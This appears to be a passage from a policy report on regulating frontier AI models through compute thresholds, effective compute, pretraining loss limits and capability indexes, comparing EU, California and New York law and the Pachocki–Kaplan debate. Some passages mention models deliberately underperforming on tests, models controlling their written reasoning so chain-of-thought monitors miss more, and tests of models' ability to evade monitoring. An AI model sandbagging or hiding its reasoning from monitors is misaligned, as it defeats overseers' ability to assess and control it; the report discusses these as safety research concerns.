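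New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definitions. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the law, a large developer must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

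| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Largest fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, large developers only |
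| Who can move the line | European Commission | Legislature | Legislature |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on the most advanced models. However, a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### How each line can move

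Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could justify a change. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The law therefore already allows for the main objection to raw counts, that better methods make a fixed number obsolete. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the law does not supply a formula for the correction. The threshold was still 10^25 when *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed compute thresholds in September.

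Article 51(3) also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the aim is to keep covering models of a given ability, it should fall as methods improve. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Anthropic cited, 10^25 operations in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, corresponds to about 9 × 10^23 in December 2026. The Commission's billion-parameter example is not far below that. If the aim is to cover only the leading models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If it had grown 4.2-fold a year, the other rate Anthropic cited, it would now be near 3 × 10^26. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 300.

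Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold. Lowering it would keep pace with models' growing abilities, but it would also bring in start-ups and academics, whom the regulator would then have to supervise. They would raise it if experience showed that the models just above it were safe. They think the mention of hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies train a model with 10^25 operations but do not make that model more dangerous. Ansari cites other researchers who have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it periodically.

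California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only make recommendations to the Legislature. The statute requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the determination is simple, and whether people outside the company can verify it. Heim and Koessler praise raw compute for the same qualities, so a department that followed this list would have trouble recommending effective compute.

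New York's new office will recommend changes every year from 2028. It can also write rules to implement the law and ask for extra reports, but the bill does not mention any power to change the definition. Since the threshold is in the statute, changing it would presumably take another act of the legislature.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Developers can make up for less compute with cleaner training data, better fine-tuning or more computation when the model answers a question. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. According to Hooker, none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over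 some other number. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, get worse with model size, but they appear in models far below either threshold.

Her main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about 5 times the compute. That gap is still large, and it supports her view that compute alone predicts performance badly. Both models also fall below 10^25 operations, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether that threshold catches the most capable models.

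Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that Hooker neglects what a threshold is for. A threshold used as a filter does not need to measure risk or rank the models above it. If it catches a harmless model, the developer only has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake. Hooker's objection is therefore most damaging if models below the threshold can be as dangerous as those above it.

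In the GPT-4 era, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could argue that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. That pattern has since weakened. In 2025 GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute. A threshold still works as a filter if the more efficient model also exceeds it, but if methods improve faster than spending grows, leading models can fall below it. The American threshold, which is ten times higher, would miss them sooner.

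Lowering the threshold would not catch everything either. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines what attackers could do with modest compute, such as producing fake images, text and cloned voices. It calculates that the compute for one academic biomedical experiment would yield hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A control strict enough to stop that would also catch call centres, spam filters and research on self-driving cars. Defenders of the threshold can fairly reply that they never meant it for such harms. Heim and Koessler think that most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all, and that laws on fraud, discrimination or privacy should apply to models of any size.

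Compute used for inference, the running of a finished model, is harder to dismiss because it can make the same model more capable after the count is finished. *Beyond Training* found that every existing threshold counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It still describes the training count as a useful first screen.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour compute thresholds, some oppose them, and others would accept them only alongside measures closer to risk. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would track the technology better than a fixed number does, but a developer planning a run in March could not know where the threshold would fall by December, and the index could be measured only once the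 model was finished. The proposal would therefore lose the early warning that is the main reason to count operations.

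## The case for measuring the model itself

Hooker's proposed index would come too late to warn a regulator before training, but it would describe the model itself. Supporters of the third position want that advantage, so they would set limits on what the trained model can do instead of counting operations, adjusted or not. Recent compute figures have helped their case. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to a model's ability than total training compute.

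The most direct approach is to test for the dangerous ability itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common ways to do this. A developer can check whether the new model scores below one it has already judged safe enough. It can test for a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as the laboratory technique required for a biological weapon. Or it can have novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the whole task, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

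Trials with human participants take a long time, and all of these tests cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Testers also have to rule out the possibility that a model is underperforming on purpose. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both looked for a more general measure that a company could track from one model to the next. They agreed that the purpose was to keep AI development from outpacing the ability to control it, but disagreed about how much to rely on a model's loss.

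### Limits on loss

In his article of 22 November 2026, Pachocki claims that most AI development techniques, though they seem to target particular skills, only harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. If so, anyone who wants to know how fast AI is advancing should watch the pretrained model, which loss measures directly.

His evidence is OpenAI's own record, which the company had never published before. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-back set of OpenAI's program code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the article, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

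| Model | Loss | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
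| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that would change the field |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers the model's perplexity, the effective number of equally likely options at each token, from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Part of Pachocki's point is that this drop sounds modest, yet soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring and alignment could speed up as much.

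He therefore proposes common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", that all developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. After reaching the milestone, developers would move on to the next limit. The plan also includes shared testing methods and a way for developers to verify one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

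OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning misses more. This is a reason to tie loss to monitoring in particular. OpenAI also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts this, and says that one of Anthropic's own models can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier ones could. But he replies that developers can build stronger monitors from the same stronger pretrained models. It is not yet known whether the monitors would improve fast enough.

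Stanciuc notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should sit or when it should take effect. There may be little time to decide. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate that Cotra and Denain calculate for 2026, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in roughly two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the rate of 2022 to 2025.

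### How strong is the evidence for loss?

Pachocki's strongest argument is that models soon score close to the maximum on tests of specific skills, after which the tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Loss, by contrast, has been a consistent measure since GPT-3.5. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if dangerous behaviour develops during that stage. The Frontier Model Forum had already recommended loss for this purpose, measured on scientific or other specialised text, because it can be tracked continuously during training, before benchmarks are usable. For instance, a company worried about biological weapons could track loss on biology papers.

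But the pairing of loss levels with abilities was made in hindsight, and it comes from a single company. Nobody knew in 2022 that models would learn mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki does not know what they will learn at 0.70, and suspects that nobody is testing for it. He sees this as a reason for caution, since a limit on loss would also cover abilities that no one has thought to test for. But not knowing which abilities will appear at which loss also makes any particular limit hard to justify, because a limit at 0.72 might hold back a harmless model and one at 0.68 might come after the dangerous ability has appeared.

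Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. This is hard to reconcile with treating pretraining as the quantity to watch, unless the industry spent those years catching up with latent abilities that GPT-4 already had. Pachocki's account allows for that reading, but loss would not have warned of the progress as it happened.

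OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of held-back code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of recent models training on more code than older ones did.

Pachocki concedes that the figure does not show what a model can do. He also points out that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, so a tiny improvement near that limit might correspond to a large gain in capability.

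### The same ruler without the reference curve

A limit on loss is less of a departure from effective compute than it appears. Anthropic's 2023 policy already suggested loss on a test set as a way to track effective compute. To turn a loss into effective compute, a developer needs one more thing, the scaling law of the reference method. Suppose that law has the common form

loss = *F* + *A* × compute^(−*k*)

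where *F* is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows, and *A* and *k* are constants fitted to a series of training runs. Reading the curve backwards gives the effective compute of any model from its loss:

effective compute = (*A* / (loss − *F*))^(1/*k*)

As long as loss always falls as effective compute rises, each loss corresponds to exactly one amount of effective compute. A promise not to go below a loss of 0.70 is then equivalent to a promise not to exceed a certain amount of effective compute. Pachocki's limits use the measurement directly, without converting it to effective compute.

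Dropping the conversion from loss to effective compute removes its errors, which can be large. For example, with illustrative values of *k* = 0.2 and a loss floor of 0.6, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.75 shrinks the gap to the floor from 0.20 to 0.15, so effective compute rises by (0.20/0.15)^5, or 4.2-fold. With a floor of 0.5, the same fall is a 2.5-fold rise. A developer testing at every fourfold increase would have to test the new model under the first assumption but not the second, although the models and their measured losses are identical. A limit set at a loss of 0.75 would apply under both assumptions.

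A loss limit also avoids the need to extrapolate, because the developer only has to score the new model. To estimate how many operations the old method would have needed, the developer usually has to extend the reference curve far beyond any run it made with that method.

Effective compute is measured in ratios, so a company can promise a test at every fourfold rise and know that the steps are comparable. Equal steps in loss are not comparable. In the example with a floor of 0.6, the fall from 0.80 to 0.75 corresponds to a 4.2-fold increase in compute, and the fall from 0.70 to 0.65 corresponds to a 32-fold increase. Someone who wants to space a series of limits sensibly therefore needs to know roughly where the floor is, which again requires the curve. This is why Pachocki's worry about an unknown floor matters in practice.

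Loss figures alone also do not show whether a model improved because its developer used more computation or better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's chart but would like to see the same figures plotted against training operations, which would let readers tell the two apart. The distinction may not matter to a company that wants to know only how capable its model is, but it would matter a great deal to a government that controls chips and not ideas.

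Anthropic's 2023 policy only required a round of tests when effective compute rose, so a measurement error would have shifted the date of a test. Pachocki's proposal would use the measurement itself to stop a developer that had not reached the monitoring milestone. An error could then hold back a safe model or let through a dangerous one, so the measurement must be much more accurate than one that only triggers tests.

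### Anthropic's reply and its own curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude. He calls loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit because it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a developer could make its figure look worse with almost no downside, and a cap on pretraining alone could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

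Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, these values are far below OpenAI's, but only the slopes are comparable because the companies use different test code.

Kaplan published the loss figures together with scores on Anthropic's capability index, a single number that combines many benchmarks. The most recent values, as 机器之心 gives them, are these:

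| Model | Month in 2026 | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (strongest released model) | – | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

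Loss fell by 0.029 in the 22 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. It fell by almost as much, 0.025, in the next seven months, counting internal models. The best internal model, which Anthropic uses in its own work, is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the index, a larger gap than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A limit that applied only at release would miss the models most likely to speed up AI research, because a company can use them without selling them.

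The two measures mostly move together, but August's internal model scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2 despite having almost the same loss.

### How a capability index works

Capability indexes borrow a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assumes that every question has a difficulty and every test-taker an ability, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models got which questions right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index it built from mathematics benchmarks:

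chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time when *a* is 1, and 95% when *a* is 3.

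This solves the problem of tests becoming too easy for newer models. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, so a hard new one can be added to the index as long as some models have been tested on both it and the older ones. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A gain of ten points is therefore half the distance between those two models. Effective compute also has no natural unit, which is why it needs a reference method.

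Anthropic has adapted Epoch's general index for internal use. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in a set of online notes on AI evaluation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and private tests, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Comparisons between companies also need care, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4 on Anthropic's index, in the publicly available one.

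### Looking for faster progress

Anthropic uses the index mainly to check whether progress has sped up. Staff choose a date, fit straight lines to the scores of the company's leading models before and after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. Because every score comes from the same index, Anthropic does not need data from other companies.

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the slope ratio depends on where the break is placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace as dangerous acceleration if automation is a plausible cause. The first factor is just short of a doubling, and the second is well above it. Anthropic attributed the jump to human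 work, so on its reading the threshold did not apply in either case. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only about one point above the old line, which gave some support to the view that Mythos Preview was an exception.

From August to November, the internal models gained 10.5 points, a rate of 42 a year, which is nearly three times the slope before Opus 4.5. Three models in three months are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic may have changed the benchmarks in the index since April. Uncertainty in each score also has a large effect on a slope measured over such a short period. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to Epoch's public index meant to estimate that uncertainty better.

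Epoch AI used a more cautious method on public models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated this. By April 2026, three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models had improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

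Epoch AI suggests that the three measures sped up because they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so companies can easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning. An index built from those benchmarks may rise quickly partly because companies train for those skills. It would not show whether ability in other fields is growing more slowly.

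Some capability measures do have a natural unit. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes, and KIberblick reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. Hours are easier to explain to a legislator than index points. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Loss does not have this problem, which is a good reason to keep it even if one accepts all of Kaplan's objections.

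### Several measures at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. These include its general ability, measured by an index like Anthropic's, and its ability to evade monitoring, measured by tests designed for that purpose. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain in it. These last two measures are closer to the danger that concerns both companies, which is AI systems improving their successors without human oversight.

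A company can understate a single number more easily than several that it measures in different ways. Faking a low index score would also cost the company sales, because customers pay for the abilities the index measures, not for a low loss.

A rule that uses several measures is harder to write, though. If a developer must stop when it crosses any one limit, the noisiest measure will cause most of the stops. If it must stop only after crossing all of them, it can continue by staying just under whichever limit is easiest to avoid. If the developer weighs the measures by judgement, outsiders have no threshold to check its opinion against, which is also the problem with the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. Pachocki's wording has the same gap, since he does not specify the "other measurements" or how they would combine with loss.

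机器之心 describes two arrangements that would make the figures easier to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who could test internal models before any release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period, in which a company would keep a new internal model out of AI research for some days after training while staff assessed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Fixed delays like these do not depend on anyone's measure of ability, but they also do not adjust to how capable the model turns out to be.

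Kaplan says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and other developers. He also describes the evidence behind his preferences as preliminary and largely circumstantial, according to oaoage, and thinks a reliable science of alignment does not yet exist. His case against a cap on loss alone has some support from outside Anthropic. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates from 19 publicly downloadable models that such a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, if the pattern holds for the leading companies.

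## How effective compute is estimated

Much of the error in an effective compute figure comes from the curve that a developer fits to smaller runs of its reference method.

### From a loss to a multiplier

The scaling law for the reference method usually has the form that the previous section used:

loss = *F* + *A* × compute^(−*k*)

Here *F* is the floor, *A* sets the height of the curve and *k* sets its steepness. The new model's effective compute is the compute at which this curve reaches that model's loss.

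The constant *A* cancels out if the developer works from one known run of the reference method. If that run used *C*₀ operations and reached a loss of *L*₀, and the new model's loss is *L*, then

effective compute = *C*₀ × ((*L*₀ − *F*) / (*L* − *F*))^(1/*k*)

so the answer depends on how far each model is from the floor.

In a made-up example, the floor is 0.60, *k* is 0.15, and the reference method reached a loss of 0.90 with 10^25 operations. A new model reaches a loss of 0.85 with the same number of operations. The gap between the loss and the floor is 0.30 for the reference method and 0.25 for the new model, a ratio of 1.2. Raising 1.2 to the power of 1/0.15, or about 6.67, gives a multiplier of about 3.4, so the new model's effective compute is about 3.4 × 10^25 operations.

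A company that tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute would not have to test this model. Small changes to the inputs can reverse that decision:

| Change to the example | Gaps to the floor | Rise in effective compute | Test due at fourfold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 and 0.25 | 3.4× | No |
| New model's loss is 0.84 | 0.30 and 0.24 | 4.4× | Yes |
| Floor is 0.50, *k* unchanged | 0.40 and 0.35 | 2.4× | No |
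| *k* is 0.12, floor unchanged | 0.30 and 0.25 | 4.6× | Yes |

An error of 0.01 in the measured loss can distort an estimate of effective compute, and the distortion grows as the loss nears its floor. At a loss of 0.70, a reading that is 0.01 too low doubles the estimate.

The row with the lower floor overstates the error, since a developer that changed the floor would also refit *k*. Suppose it had a second reference run, in which 10^23 operations gave a loss of 1.20. A curve with a floor of 0.50 passes through both runs only if *k* is about 0.12, and the rise in effective compute is then 3.0-fold instead of 2.4-fold. Between the two runs, this curve never differs from the original by more than about 0.005 in loss, so more runs of similar size would hardly show which is right. The curves differ more at lower losses. For a model with a loss of 0.75, the original gives a 100-fold rise and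 the refitted one a 49-fold rise. An error in the floor therefore has little effect on the estimate when the new model is slightly better than the reference runs, but a large effect when it is far better. A company can limit this error by updating its reference method often, though it must then link each new reference to the old one.

Published scaling laws show how steep the conversion is. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, solve it for compute:

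compute = 5.4 × 10^19 / (loss − 1.69)^6.5

By this formula, reaching a loss of 2.20 takes about 4.3 × 10^21 operations, and reaching 2.15 takes about 8.4 × 10^21, almost twice as many. Researchers disagree about the 1.69, which is the lowest loss the formula allows. Another team fitted the same Chinchilla data and got 1.8, and estimates for other collections of web text run from 1.68 to 2.01.

### Fits to past models

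Researchers outside the companies rarely have a series of reference runs, so they can instead collect the published results of many models and use statistics to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how quickly better methods increase effective compute in image recognition. It first estimates how much a model improves when its compute doubles, and how much models improve each year when compute stays the same. Comparing the two rates gives the time it takes for better methods to improve models as much as one doubling of compute would. The estimate is about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months.

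Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which had enough information to use. Every model had a score on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

Their scaling law has one term for the number of parameters and one for the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods increase the effective amount of each by a constant percentage per year, so that a 2020 model performs as a larger 2015 model trained on more text would. Because training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective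 data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* first estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold saving a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the statistical model, and the ten that best predicted language models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. The conference version of the paper widened the interval to about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

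Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold. Raw compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison in their data directly shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. They also set the floor to zero because they could not estimate it from their data, and reported that including a nonzero floor did not change the halving time in practice. This agrees with the made-up example, where refitting the curve makes up for much of the error in the floor.

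The fit gives only imprecise estimates for individual inventions. For the Transformer, it gives a 7.2-fold saving, with an interval of 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold.

This kind of estimate is a residual, the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. The residual also includes things other than better algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of cleaner training text from that of better use of the same text, and researchers may have adopted more flattering ways of scoring their models over the years.

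A harder problem is that the fit treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. A company with better methods may also buy more chips, and the fit can then attribute the effect of better methods to more chips, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this bias, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the study's lead authors, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed little.

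### Removing innovations one at a time

A direct way to check a residual is to measure how much compute each modern component of a model saves. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

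Most changes turned out to be worth less than a factor of two:

| Modern component | Older equivalent | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | The same step after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, which marks each token's position in the text | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
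| SwiGLU, a non-linear step in each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of each update | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Even these numbers depend on the set-up. Other teams have estimated the saving from rotary encoding at 10% to 30%, and at 70%.

The researchers then tested whether the savings multiply, as the standard theory assumes. They compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the design that language models commonly used before it. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For the changes made since the first Transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring each saving separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than in its own car, so the test exaggerates how much the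 new engine contributed.

The estimate also depends on how it is calculated. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but individual training runs gave 2.7 for the same pair of recipes.

Adding other researchers' estimates for better training data, better ways of splitting text and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes whose savings grow with the size of the training run: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training text. They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of well-known models in 2023, and estimated a total of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.

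This extended the curves far beyond the measurements, since their largest Transformers took about 10^18 operations to train and their LSTMs less than 10^17. Changing the difference in steepness between the two curves by 25% either way, while holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, gives a total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, a range that spans a factor of more than 70. Letting the curves shift at that point too widens the range to between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold. Only the first range is a fair test, because the second includes curves that do not fit the measured losses.

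I think the small-scale experiments are much stronger evidence than the extrapolated total. They found that single changes help little, and help less when combined. Others can repeat these measurements, since the team published its code and needed only eight Nvidia V100 chips for three days.

### Paired runs inside a company

A developer can use the same technique to estimate its own multiplier before committing to a large run. It trains small models with the reference method and the new method on the same text, then compares how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a public version of this test. The researchers shrank GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 1.5 billion parameters to about 165 million, added several known improvements, and calculated how much more compute the model would have needed to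 reach the same loss without each one.

The comparison is fair only if the developer tunes both methods equally well. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with settings from an earlier study, it reached a loss of 6.5. One of those settings was suited to a much smaller training dataset, and turning it off lowered the loss to 5.9. If they had kept it on, they would have overstated how much compute the Transformer saves compared with the LSTM.

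To compare the methods fairly, researchers trained models of 11 sizes with eight learning rates each, using 5% of the text for a full run. They used the results to predict the best learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, for all other sizes. Both models must also finish training before they are compared, because developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss.

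The developer then has to retrain with all the changes at once. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. A company that found six 1.2-fold improvements in separate tests and multiplied them would claim a gain of about 3-fold. If the improvements overlapped as much as those Gundlach and colleagues tested, the real gain could be well under 2-fold.

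Amodei also guessed that such improvements added up to about 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that part of this is probably double counting. In its example, a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed. The company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%, which they can fairly regard as a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency. But the count of operations already includes the higher utilisation, so including it in the multiplier as well would inflate effective compute by half. The writer admits to having no experience of training language models, but the arithmetic is correct regardless.

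Once the company has trained its new model at full size, it can measure the multiplier instead of forecasting it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies do this and gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. According to its scaling law for the 2025 methods, matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10^26 operations. The multiplier is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.

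Alternatively, the company could use the 2026 methods to train a model with only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025. In the example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, a multiplier of 2.5. The two estimates differ because some methods save more compute in larger runs.

Davidson prefers the equal-compute calculation for forecasting how fast AI could improve if companies had no additional chips. For a safety trigger, the full-size calculation is the right one, because the trigger concerns the model that the company has actually trained, and effective compute for that model rose tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

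### Estimates from a capability index

All of these methods use loss, which misses improvements made after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with the capability index that it builds from public benchmarks. Its researchers fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores in all, and assumed that

capability = slope × ln(compute) + quality

where quality stands for everything that makes a model better without extra compute.

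They estimated the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models that Meta trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average slope was 0.168. They then calculated the quality of leading models, which rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 6-fold a year.

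The slope has a large effect on this result. Slopes of 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two Llama families give savings of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while the slope of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. When the slope is shallow, extra compute explains little of the improvement in leading models, so the calculation attributes the rest to better methods. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others but had no strong reason to leave it out. With all three families, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

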